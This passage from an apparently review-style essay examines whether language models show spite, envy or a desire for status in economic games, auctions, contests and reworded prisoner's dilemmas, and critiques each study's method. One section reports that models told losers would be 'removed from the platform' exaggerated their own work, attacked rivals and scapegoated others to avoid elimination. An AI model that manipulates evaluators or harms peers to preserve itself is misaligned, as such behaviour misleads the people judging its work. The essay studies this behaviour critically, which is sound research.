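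The models' questionnaire answers can also be checked against their behavior, and the two match poorly. Mistral Small's ratings reached 6.4 on some items, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe the model as consistently cooperative in the allocation game. Results also differ between questionnaires. Gemini wrote the most hostile reflection about a rival but was the most modest model when it compared itself with a sibling.

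Some of the scores may also reflect a tendency to agree with any item. On the first questionnaire, all the models agreed with the benign items on average, with means above 4, but their means for the malicious items were also between about 3.2 and 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 mini scored almost the same on both kinds. Adding items where agreement indicates a lack of envy, such as "I am pleased when another model does better than I do", would help test for this, since a model that agreed with them as strongly as with the envious items would be showing a tendency to agree rather than envy.

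Ramamoorthy and colleagues go further and conclude from the workplace questionnaire that models cannot turn envy into self-improvement as people do. They base this on a correlation of −0.80 between the models' and people's factor loadings for the "challenge" items. A factor loading describes how closely the answers to one item vary with a factor common to the whole set, not how strongly anyone agrees with the item or what they do after a rival succeeds. The negative correlation shows that the items group together differently for models than for people, so the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in both.

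On the sibling questionnaire, most models rated themselves as more supportive, reliable or understanding than their sibling, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues call narcissism. These ratings don't measure a desire for status, because someone can have a high opinion of themselves without being willing to give up anything to rank higher.

### Debates that only one model can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) studies how models behave when a prompt makes winning important. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked in a group on factual questions, research proposals and persuasive essays. In each round, every model wrote a proposal after seeing all the earlier ones. In the competitive version, the prompt said that the evaluator would adopt the proposal of only one winner, and that the loser would get nothing and be "removed from the platform".

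Another language model scored the proposals from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims and aggression towards others. The table shows the average of the four scores. The last column shows the results when an outside judge also gave feedback on the quality of the work after each round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Only one winner | Only one winner, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
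| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The models mostly exaggerated the value of their own work and attacked that of others. In the research proposals, the score for exaggeration rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and the score for aggression from 0.06 to 1.59. Under the scoring guide, aggression includes describing a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, so some of that increase may be ordinary criticism. The quality of the work also declined, with the factuality score of the persuasive essays falling from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1.

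In another version, the models voted each round for the worst proposal, and the group eliminated its author. Ma and colleagues had a language model score the votes for scapegoating, meaning bad reviews that a model gives to protect itself. In the persuasive essays, this score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, and the score for openly expressing a wish to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80.

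These results show that models readily compete when told to, but not that they value winning for itself. The prompt attached a reward to winning and a threat to losing, so even a model that didn't care about rank had reason to promote its own proposal. Ma and colleagues could have separated these motives by announcing a winner but telling the models beforehand that the result would have no consequences.

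There is also little evidence on whether the behaviour outlasts the instruction. After the debates, Ma and colleagues gave each model a questionnaire twice, telling it once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result. The models mostly praised their rivals, and Ma and colleagues interpret this as kindness that the competition had overridden. But the questionnaire repeated the threat of removal and included the record of the debate, so the models were still in the competition when they answered.

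Their answers also varied too much to show a settled attitude. When models in groups of four were told they had lost, they almost always accepted the punishment, and said that another model deserved it more in at most 2 per cent of cases. In groups of ten, the same four models blamed another model in at least 92 per cent of cases, according to the appendix of *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025). The larger groups were also given a more detailed questionnaire, so either the wording or the number of rivals could explain the change.

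To test properly whether the effects of competition last, researchers would tell models that the competition was over, give them a new task without the threat, and compare them with models that had just finished an ordinary debate. A debate does not change a model's parameters, so any lasting effect would have to come from the transcript still in its prompt. Training that rewards rank, by contrast, could change the parameters.

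## Bidding to hurt a rival in auctions

In a second-price auction, a bidder who expects to lose can still hurt the winner. The highest losing bid sets the price, so if that bid is hers, every dollar she adds to it costs the winner a dollar and costs her nothing, as long as she still loses. Suppose the object is worth 4 to her and 10 to a rival who bids 10. If she bids 4, he makes a profit of 6, and if she bids 9, he makes 1. But if he bids less than she expected, say 7, her bid of 9 wins and she pays 7 for something worth 4 to her.

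Companies have accused each other of bidding to hurt a rival. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, in which the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Such bids need not be spiteful, because a phone company can profit later from a competitor's higher costs. Strangers bidding in a laboratory auction can't profit later in this way.

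### How far above value a spiteful bidder goes

*The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) derives the equilibrium for spiteful bidders. In its model, a winner's utility is her value minus the price, and a loser's utility is −w times the winner's profit. The loser's utility is the spiteful utility x − wy from the first section with x = 0, since a losing bidder earns nothing.

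Take two bidders with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, who both follow the same rule B(v). Suppose a bidder with value v raises her bid to what someone with a slightly higher value would bid. This matters in two cases:

- If the rival's value is almost the same as hers, she now wins instead of losing. She pays about B(v), for a loss of B(v) − v. She also misses the chance to see the rival take that loss, which was worth w(B(v) − v) to her.
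- If the rival's value is higher, which happens with probability 1 − v, she still loses but makes him pay more. Each extra unit he pays is worth w to her.

At the best bid, the costs in the first case equal the gains in the second:

(1 + w)(B(v) − v) = w(1 − v)B′(v)

where B′(v) is the slope of the bidding rule. A bidder with a value of 1 never faces a rival with a higher value, so she has no reason to overbid and bids 1. Trying a straight line through that point, B(v) = v + k(1 − v), gives k = w/(1 + 2w), and so

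B(v) = v + w(1 − v)/(1 + 2w) = (w + (1 + w)v)/(1 + 2w)

Bidders with low values overbid the most, because they will probably lose and can therefore raise the price at little risk.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so a rival can reduce his profit only by outbidding him. The same kind of reasoning gives the condition (1 + w)(v − B(v)) = vB′(v), whose solution is B(v) = (1 + w)v/(2 + w). Here the amount that spite adds to a bid grows with the bidder's value. The table compares a self-interested bidder with a spiteful one whose w is 0.5.

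| Value | Second-price, self-interested | Second-price, spiteful | First-price, self-interested | First-price, spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Spite raises the seller's average revenue. With two self-interested bidders, the seller earns 1/3 on average in either auction format. With two spiteful bidders and w = 0.5, the seller earns 0.4 in the first-price auction and 0.5 in the second-price auction. In the latter, the bidders' combined expected profit falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

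Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham reached matching results with a different formula in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2007). Their bidders put a weight s on competitors' losses and 1 − s on their own profit. This is equivalent to setting w = s/(1 − s), so w = 0.5 corresponds to s = 1/3. Substituting for w gives a bid of (v + s)/(1 + s) in the second-price auction and v/(2 − s) in the first-price auction. As s approaches 1, the first-price bid approaches the bidder's full value, which fits their finding that spite makes first-price bids "more truthful". Like Morgan and colleagues, they found that the number of bidders does not affect the second-price bid.

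Envy can produce much the same bids as spite. A loser earns nothing while the winner usually makes a profit, so the loser is behind, and her utility under the Fehr-Schmidt formula is −α times the winner's profit. Overbidding in an ordinary auction is therefore not enough to distinguish an envious bidder from a spiteful one. That would require an auction in which the loser has other income that keeps her ahead of the winner.

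### Why people bid above value

People often overbid in second-price auctions. In John Kagel and Dan Levin's 1993 experiment, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent equalled it and 6 per cent were below it, according to Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. Other experiments have found much less overbidding, and Morgan and colleagues point out that at least one early study did not allow bids above value.

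Spite is only one possible reason. The next table gives the equilibrium bids under four motives for two bidders with uniformly distributed values. A risk-averse bidder values a profit of t at t^ρ, with ρ below 1, and j is the pleasure of winning, measured in money.

| Motive | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | v/2 | v |
| Spite | (1 + w)v/(2 + w) | v + w(1 − v)/(1 + 2w) |
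| Risk aversion | v/(1 + ρ) | v |
| Joy of winning | v/2 + j | v + j |

Spite and risk aversion predict identical first-price bids when ρ equals 1/(1 + w). Morgan and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of bidders and any distribution of values, so first-price auctions alone cannot distinguish the two. They cite an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people in two-bidder first-price auctions bid about 0.667 of their value. A spiteful bidder with a w of 1 and a self-interested, risk-averse bidder with a ρ of one half would both bid this way. Joy of winning fits poorly because it predicts that bids rise by half of any increase in value and that people with low values bid more than their value.

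Risk aversion makes no difference in a second-price auction, because bidding one's value is best whatever the others do. That leaves joy of winning and confusion as the main alternatives to spite as explanations for overbidding. Confusion is plausible because people who overbid usually lose nothing by it. They lose money only if the highest rival bid falls between their value and their own bid. People overbid much less in ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder remains and anyone who stays in past their value can see the loss coming. This fits confusion, but spite also predicts less overbidding in an ascending auction with three or more bidders, since only the last two can affect the price.

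### Experiments that separate spite from mistakes

Spiteful bidding is safer when a bidder knows what the object is worth to a rival. In Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, groups of four bid three times with the same values. Each bidder knew only their own value in the first round, also one rival's in the second, and everyone's in the third.

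In the second-price auctions, bidders with the lower value in a pair overbid 13.8 per cent of the time before they learned the other bidder's value and 31.6 per cent afterwards. For bidders with the higher value, the rate fell slightly, from 14.2 to 11.9 per cent. Some of the increase among lower-value bidders may be carelessness, because a bidder who knows she will lose has little reason to bid carefully. Their underbidding also rose, but only from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent.

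When bidders knew one another's values, the bidder with the second-highest value bid about 0.2 more for each extra unit that the object was worth to the top bidder. The two bidders below her, whose bids were unlikely to set the price, did not respond noticeably. When second-place bidders bid above their own value, they stayed at or below the top bidder's value about 90 per cent of the time, so a wish to win explains few of these overbids. In a questionnaire, 24 of the 40 participants said they had overbid, and half of those volunteered that they had done so to reduce the winner's earnings.

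*Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* (2011) reports a simpler test with students in Japan. One bidder valued the object at 700 yen and the other at 800, and both knew this. In sealed second-price auctions, the lower-value bidders overbid 47 per cent of the time and the higher-value bidders 20 per cent. When bidders knew only their own value, this difference disappeared, and bids were close to value on average. Many people who act spitefully when they know they will lose may therefore look self-interested in the standard auction.

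David Cooper and Hanming Fang's 2008 experiment was less conclusive. They gave each of two bidders a hint about the other's value and varied how accurate it was. The overbidding was consistent with both spite and joy of winning, according to *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*. Andreoni and colleagues note that Cooper and Fang favoured a version of joy of winning.

*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) removed the risk of winning. Subjects submitted an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and then submitted a final bid no lower than their first. Anyone who stayed below the announced bid was certain to lose but could still raise the winner's price. Losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so they had little reason to keep trying to win this one. The winner could not tell whether a high price came from spite or ordinary competition,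 so losers could not use it to teach the winner a lesson.

In 383 of 768 cases, subjects made a final bid without trying to win. Nearly 70 per cent of these bids did either no harm or as much as possible. Five subjects did the maximum harm at every opportunity, and six never did any. The linear model predicts this split when harm is free, because anyone with a w even slightly above zero should do as much harm as possible. The experiment therefore shows how common spite is but not how much people would pay to act on it. Envy is harder to rule out, though Kimbrough and Reiss found that the fixed price, which affected how much the losers earned, had no detectable effect on how much harm the losers did.

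### How language models bid

Shah and colleagues ran the standard auctions with five language models and compared the results with human data. The current version of their paper dates from September 2026, but the models are from 2024 and 2025. Bidders had private values in five of the seven formats: a first-price auction, two second-price auctions and two ascending auctions. In the other two formats, the object was worth the same unknown amount to everyone. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model, and each bidder saw only its own value or its own estimate of the common value.

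The original human bids were mostly unavailable, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures by simulating bids. They assumed that each person bids at, above or below the equilibrium, took the share of people in each group from published results, and chose the sizes of the errors to match a published average or regression. They consider the results good enough to compare the direction of errors and the difficulty of different auctions, but not to compare sizes precisely.

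The table covers the two formats with independent private values. "Error" is the average distance from the equilibrium bid, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The other columns show the share of errors that were overbids, excluding bids within 2 per cent of equilibrium.

| Bidder | Second-price error (%) | Overbids among errors (%) | First-price error (%) | Overbids among errors (%) |
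|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 5.6 | 92 | 24.8 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 19 | 27.6 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 | About 67 | 24.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 0 | 27.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | One error only | 0.1 | No errors |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 6 | 38.2 | 18 |

In second-price auctions, where people mostly overbid, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid below value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid, as people do, but not consistently. In the other sealed second-price auction, where bidders' values had a shared component, 70 per cent of its errors were underbids.

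Spite can't explain Claude's high bids in first-price auctions either. With three bidders, a self-interested bidder bids two-thirds of her value, and Claude's average error implies a bid of about 83 per cent. Under Morgan and colleagues' formula for n bidders, 1 − 1/(n + w(n − 1)), a bid that high requires a w of about 1.4. A bidder that spiteful would exceed her value in the second-price auction by an average of about 37 per cent of the mean value. Claude's errors there averaged less than 10 per cent and went in both directions. Spite fits GPT-4o and Gemini even worse, since they overbid in first-price auctions and underbid in second-price ones. Risk aversion could explain their high first-price bids, and a rough habit of bidding a little below value in any auction could explain both errors.

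GPT-5-mini, the only model in the group that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly at equilibrium. In second-price auctions, even slight spite (w = 0.01) would have raised its average error to about 1 per cent, but its actual error was 0.2 per cent. In the ascending auctions, it stated the best strategy and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues have no bids from it in those formats.

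The models resembled people more closely in which auctions they bid poorly in. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, and did better with an ascending price wherever there were enough bids to compare. As in online marketplaces, GPT-4o bid late more often when the auction had a fixed end, placing 63 per cent of decisive bids in the last period, compared with 7 per cent when late bids extended the auction. These similarities in task difficulty and bid timing are little evidence of whether a bidder cares what the others earn. The resemblance was also limited in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which reran nine experiments from operations research, including a first-price auction experiment on regret. Models often reproduced the direction of a human effect but not the spread of people's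 choices.

### Whether underbidding is kindness or error

A loser who bids below value lowers the price the winner pays, so underbidding could be generous. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) provide evidence in *Engineering Simplicity* that it is mostly a mistake. They had four models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values between 0 and 49, and then ran the same auction with an ascending price. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

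| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Bidders in the ascending auction did not learn when others dropped out, so leaving early would have helped a rival just as a low bid does in the sealed auction. A generous model should therefore have done both. GPT-4o and Gemma underbid most in the sealed auction but nearly stopped when they only had to decide whether to stay in at the current price. Setting out the possible payoffs in the prompt also roughly halved the models' errors. These results suggest that the models underbid by mistake rather than out of generosity, though this is less certain for Gemini, which improved only a little with the ascending price.

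A spiteful bidder who understood the sealed auction would bid above value. But if the underbidding is a mistake, it is weaker evidence against spite, because a spiteful bidder who wrongly shaded its bid as if in a first-price auction might still bid below value. The results show that any spite in these models was too weak to outweigh their errors. GPT-5-mini made hardly any errors, so its bids are the strongest evidence that a model did not act on spite.

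But Shah and colleagues also instructed every bidder, "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit." They defend this as standard practice, since experiments pay human subjects more for bidding well and encourage them to earn as much as they can. However, paying people gives them a reason to care about profit while leaving them free to give some of it up to hurt a rival, and many do. A model receives no pay, and telling it to put profit first means telling it to set any other preference aside. GPT-5-mini's equilibrium bids therefore show that it can follow the instruction, but they don't show how it would bid without one.

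Another possibility is that models recall the textbook answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models play well-known games by reproducing published solutions, so they lack the systematic departures from theory that people show. This account fits GPT-5-mini well, but not GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, which missed the solution to the second-price auction even though it is one of the best-known results in economics.

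The standard auction is also a weak test of spite, because bidders do not know who will lose. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, the pattern that indicated spite disappeared when bidders lacked this knowledge. Models might look self-interested in the standard auction for the same reason.

### An auction with no stated goal

A better test would combine Kimbrough and Reiss's design with known values, and its prompt would explain the payments without giving the model a goal. Suppose a model's value is 40 and its rival's is 80. The model bids, learns that the rival has made a final bid of 80, and may then change its own bid to any whole number from 0 to 79. The model is certain to lose, and the rival's profit will be 80 minus the model's bid.

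The table shows what each kind of agent would do in three versions of the auction. In the second, the model receives 100 for losing, which keeps it ahead of the rival whatever it bids. In the third, the rival is a computer program whose profit goes to nobody.

| Version | Self-interest | Inequity aversion | Relative standing or spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser receives nothing | Indifferent | Bids 79 | Bids 79 |
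| Loser receives 100 | Indifferent | Bids 0 | Bids 79 |
| Rival is a program | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |

The third version adapts a proposal by Morgan and colleagues to compare people's bids against human rivals with their bids against machines programmed to bid the same way. The comparison matters here because an indifferent model still has to choose a number, and it may well stay at 40, since textbooks recommend bidding one's value. A model that bids 79 against a program is following a habit or misreading the task. If it bids 79 only when a person loses money, neither habit nor misreading explains the bid.

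Researchers could test whether a model is spiteful by letting it harm the rival for free, and measure how spiteful it is by charging it to do so. If raising the rival's price by 10 costs the model 1, a spiteful model should pay only if w is above 0.1. An envious model in the first version should pay if α is above one ninth. Researchers could then repeat all the tests with the sentence about maximising expected profit put back in. If a model harms the rival only when that sentence is absent, the instruction has been hiding the preference, and existing auction results would understate spite.

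### Contests in which losers also pay

Auctions in which only the winner pays limit what a bidder can lose through spite. In an all-pay auction, the losers pay too. Everyone also pays in a Tullock contest, but spending more only improves the odds of winning. A player who spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). Lobbying and litigation are common examples.

Spite raises spending in such a contest. Let the prize be worth V to both players, and let x be a player's own spending and y the rival's. A self-interested player's best spending satisfies Vy/(x + y)² = 1, so each player spends V/4 in equilibrium. A spiteful player also values keeping the prize from the rival. If w is the weight on the rival's loss, this multiplies the benefit of a higher chance of winning by 1 + w, and each player spends (1 + w)V/4. Together they spend three-quarters of the prize's value when w is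 0.5 and all of it when w is 1, in which case neither gains anything on average.

Joy of winning also raises spending. If winning brings an extra pleasure worth j, each player spends (V + j)/4. Varying the size of the prize would help to distinguish spite from joy of winning, because the extra spending grows with V under spite but stays fixed under joy of winning. *Spite vs. risk* tested people in second-price all-pay auctions, where spite and risk aversion predict different bids, and found that spite explained the bids better.

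In May 2026, Teo reviewed 15 comparisons of language models with human subjects. None covered a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

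## Whether choices in a prompted game show a preference

A preference is more than a record of past choices, because it also predicts choices the agent has not yet made. If a model gives away half its money as a dictator because it dislikes being ahead, it should do the same when the instructions use different words, and it should show the same dislike in other games. This suggests four tests:

- Rewording: the agent makes the same choices when the words change but the payoffs don't.
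- Price: the agent becomes less willing to pay for an outcome as its price rises.
- Consistency: different tasks that measure the same preference give similar answers.
- Prediction: a utility function fitted to some choices also predicts choices in new settings.

Passing one test, such as consistency, is not enough to show a preference. Suppose a dictator always gives away half her tokens, however much each is worth to the recipient. Her choices are perfectly consistent, because they match those of someone maximising the product of the two payoffs. But a model could also give away half out of habit. Rewording the game can expose the habit, as it did when Cook and colleagues turned the dictator game into a decision about rent and several models gave very different amounts.

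### Renaming the actions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, reworded the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more in each round, but cooperating raises the pair's total. Copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds, answering without reasoning first. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, in per cent.

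| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name for the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No name, payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated almost all the time when the prompt called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and between 36 and 52 per cent of the time when it called them Circle and Square. The second result is similar to tossing a coin, so the models had not simply become selfish. But an agent that cared enough about the total payoff would cooperate whatever the actions were called, and these models did not. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 new games with neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated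 between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

Even with the familiar labels, the larger models soon defected when they played against Llama 3 8B, which defected. Their cooperation with each other could therefore reflect either concern for the other player or a strategy for keeping a profitable partnership going.

Llama 3 8B looked self-interested in the original game, but this also depended on the wording. When the prompt didn't name the game, the model cooperated about half the time on average, and every time when the researchers made it give its most probable answer. It seems to have defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma, rather than because it compared the payoffs.

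Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also read off this model's provisional answer after each layer. With the familiar labels, the probability of cooperating rose to 95 per cent in the late layers before the last layer cut it to 39 per cent. There was no late rise when the labels were Circle and Square. Their results contradict their claim that the size of the final cut matches how different models behave when they reason step by step. Llama 3 70B ended with the highest probability of cooperating, yet it almost always defected after reasoning.

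These models date from 2024, but newer ones can be sensitive to the prompt too. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, measured how much weight models put on another person's payoff. Most models changed only slightly between two types of prompt, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial. The order of the options also seemed to matter. But some of the change between prompts may be reasonable, because one type had the model choose for itself and the other had it predict what others would prefer.

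Some patterns survive rewording of the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, GPT-4 played people with different political views and judged whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Right-leaning characters generally found the increase fairer. The pattern held in ten other scenarios and in ten more that GPT-4 had designed to break it, but translating the prompt into ten languages made it less clear. The prompt stated the character's politics every time, so the result shows GPT-4's stable idea of what conservatives and socialists think rather than a stable view of its own.

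### Recalling the answers to famous games

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that language models reproduce published solutions, which gives Teo a general reason to distrust results from well-known games. People have limited time, memory and attention, so their choices depart from the textbook solution in systematic ways. Teo writes a human choice as that solution plus a correction, δ, for these departures. A language model can reproduce the solution to a famous game without calculating it, so its δ there should be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game it would have to calculate, and would make errors of its own.

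The main objection is that models often depart from the textbook solutions, sometimes by more than people do. In one study from Teo's own review, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people, although the textbook solution is never to cooperate. The review also finds that models divide money more equally than people in dictator and ultimatum games, and BFI describes models that offer more than half. Teo's account fits better in games where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, because models come closer to the solution than people do.

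One could reply that models recall something other than the solution, since their training text also contains many fair splits and much praise of cooperation. Teo responds similarly to the objection that a prompt can make a model act fairly or fear losses, arguing that the model is then reproducing examples of people who behaved that way. This may well be true, but it weakens the prediction, because if a model can recall either the solution or the human departure from it, we can't predict which it will choose from the fact that a game is famous.

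The prisoner's dilemma results show why it is difficult to infer a preference from a model's choices. Although the original prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, the three larger models cooperated. The smallest model defected, but only when the prompt included the game's name. All four models may have relied on familiar text, even though they made opposite choices.

Models do not reliably reproduce what human subjects did, either. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* repeated Charness and Rabin's allocation games, which were almost certainly in the models' training data. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the original subjects. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximize the total payoff, while Llama 3 70B tended to maximize its own.

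Teo proposes two ways to detect recall. Researchers could present the same game in at least five equivalent wordings. Human departures from the solution should stay fairly constant across them, while recalled departures should vary. Researchers could also invent games, after searching public training data to make sure the payoffs and names do not appear there.

The 48 games with neutral labels resemble the second proposal. Qwen 2.5 72B did best, but it played close to an equilibrium in only 42 per cent of them, and Llama 3 70B never did. This fits Teo's prediction that models make errors in unfamiliar games. A new game keeps the model from recalling the answer, but its choice may then reflect a mistake rather than a preference.

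### Changing the stakes and the price

A model that recalls an answer may also pay too little attention to prices, as models generally did in Liu and colleagues' punishment experiment. Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a different test, because it leaves relative prices unchanged, and an agent with linear utility should not change its choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) did this with five models and 20,000 plays. Higher stakes raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, and the size of the effect varied between prompt languages. (The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the objective differently, so the language itself may not be the cause.)

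These changes don't rule out a stable preference, because choices are noisy. Suppose cooperating is worth d more than defecting at the original stakes, s is the number that multiplies the payoffs, and λ is the amount of noise. A common model of noisy choice gives

probability of cooperating = 1/(1 + e^(−sd/λ))

Higher stakes push this probability towards 1 if d is positive and towards 0 if d is negative, so two models with fixed preferences can move in opposite directions. But in a single decision, this kind of noise cannot take a model from 60 per cent cooperation to 40 per cent, because the probability never crosses one half. It also cannot explain why Sonnet 4.5's gifts in the dictator game fell and then rose as the stakes increased.

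### From simple choices to social dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested consistency and prediction together. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B completed 15 instruments that measure preferences, including Kerschbamer's test and other choices between allocations. In several instruments, the model had to trade money against an environmental benefit.

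The same models then played three social dilemmas with one partner. In the public goods game, contributions cost the contributor money but usually raise the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose money unless their contributions reach a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds and came in 500 versions that differed in payoffs, starting gaps between the players, and partners.

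Abels and colleagues described all these choices with one utility function. Apart from a scale factor, it is

U = m[(1 − a)x + ay] − q|x − y| + eE

Here x is the model's own payoff, y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weight a divides concern for money between the two players. The agent dislikes a gap if q is positive and seeks one if q is negative. The weights m and e and the absolute value of q add up to one. Abels and colleagues also estimated how noisy, short-sighted and repetitive each model was, to avoid mistaking errors for preferences.

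Without a persona, the models looked much more generous in the 15 instruments than in the games. In the instruments, a was about one half, meaning the models valued a dollar for the other player as much as one for themselves. In all three games, a was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games.

Abels and colleagues used the preferences measured by the instruments to predict choices in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more in every game than these preferences predicted. This may be partly because the partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt disclosed. A model might give less weight to the payoff of a partner that behaves like a machine than to that of a passive recipient in an allocation task.

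The estimates of q were close to zero in both the instruments and the games, so the models seemed to care little about inequality. But this says almost nothing about spite or a wish to be ahead, because the utility function cannot represent either. Converted into the Fehr-Schmidt parameters, it gives

α = q/m − a and β = q/m + a

Since a cannot be negative, β cannot be smaller than α, so competitive and spiteful agents, which have a positive α and a negative β, do not fit. A competitive agent's dislike of being behind and enjoyment of being ahead could cancel out, leaving q near zero. Abels and colleagues' "inequality seeking" is also a stranger motive than competitiveness, because an agent with a negative q and no concern for the partner's money enjoys a gap even when it is the poorer player.

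In the second part of the study, each model received one of 24 personas that specified what it should value. One persona was indifferent to everything, and the other 23 had target weights. The table compares the target for q with the average estimate.

| Target for q | Estimate from games | Estimate from instruments |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

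The models followed extreme instructions closely and moderate ones loosely. If the rest of the weight is on money, an extra token of inequality is worth one token of payoff at a q of −0.5, but only about 0.37 at a q of −0.27. Other preferences also varied between games. Models told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma.

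Abels and colleagues then used everything they had estimated in one game to predict choices in another, and compared these predictions with those for an ideal agent that followed its persona perfectly. The transferred estimates predicted the model's actual choices at least as often as the ideal agent did in most comparisons, including every one for the collective-risk dilemma. They were less reliable for predicting the resulting payoffs and environmental outcomes. For all three models, estimates from the common-pool dilemma predicted the outcomes of the public goods game worse than the ideal agent did.

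This is the best evidence that the choices reflect something stable, but much of the stability may come from the prompt. The predictions covered the 23 personas, and a model given "you care deeply about equality" before both games would be likely to act consistently. There is some sign that the models themselves also contribute, because estimates of q from one game usually matched those from another more closely than they matched the instructions. The models therefore tended to depart from the instructions in similar ways across games. Since Abels and colleagues used only one wording of each persona and game, these shared departures might disappear with another wording.

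### Preferences on request

Other studies confirm that a short instruction can make a model act as if it had a particular preference. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which first appeared in 2023 with results from GPT-3, was an early example. Its 2026 revision tested four later models with prompts saying that they cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. With few exceptions, the models made choices that fit the preference they were given.

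The researchers then looked for the mixture of roles that best matched people's choices in six dictator games. Depending on the model, the best mixture was 51 to 56 per cent selfish, 37 to 49 per cent concerned with the total and at most 10 per cent concerned with fairness. In a new set of two-stage games, these mixtures roughly halved the squared error, from 0.182 for models without a role to 0.094. Giving a model roles can therefore help predict people's choices, even when the model's choices without a role do not.

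In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 open-weight models to play hostile characters as well as selfish ones in an ultimatum game over €40. The prompts used five personality levels. The lowest described someone who puts fairness and cooperation first, and the highest described someone who is ruthless and willing to harm others for gain. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32. Responders accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

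As proposers, the models made the fair offer 91 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 17 per cent at the highest. For people with low and high scores on a matching personality test, the figures were 90 and 34 per cent. As responders, the models accepted the €8 in 69 per cent of cases at the lowest level, 92 per cent at the middle level and 75 per cent at the highest. People with darker personalities rejected the offer much more often. (The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its data show acceptance falling.)

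The models' stated reasons changed more consistently than their decisions. The share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89 per cent at the lowest level to 9 per cent at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personas changed the responders' explanations but not their choices, perhaps because training had given the models a strong tendency to accept.

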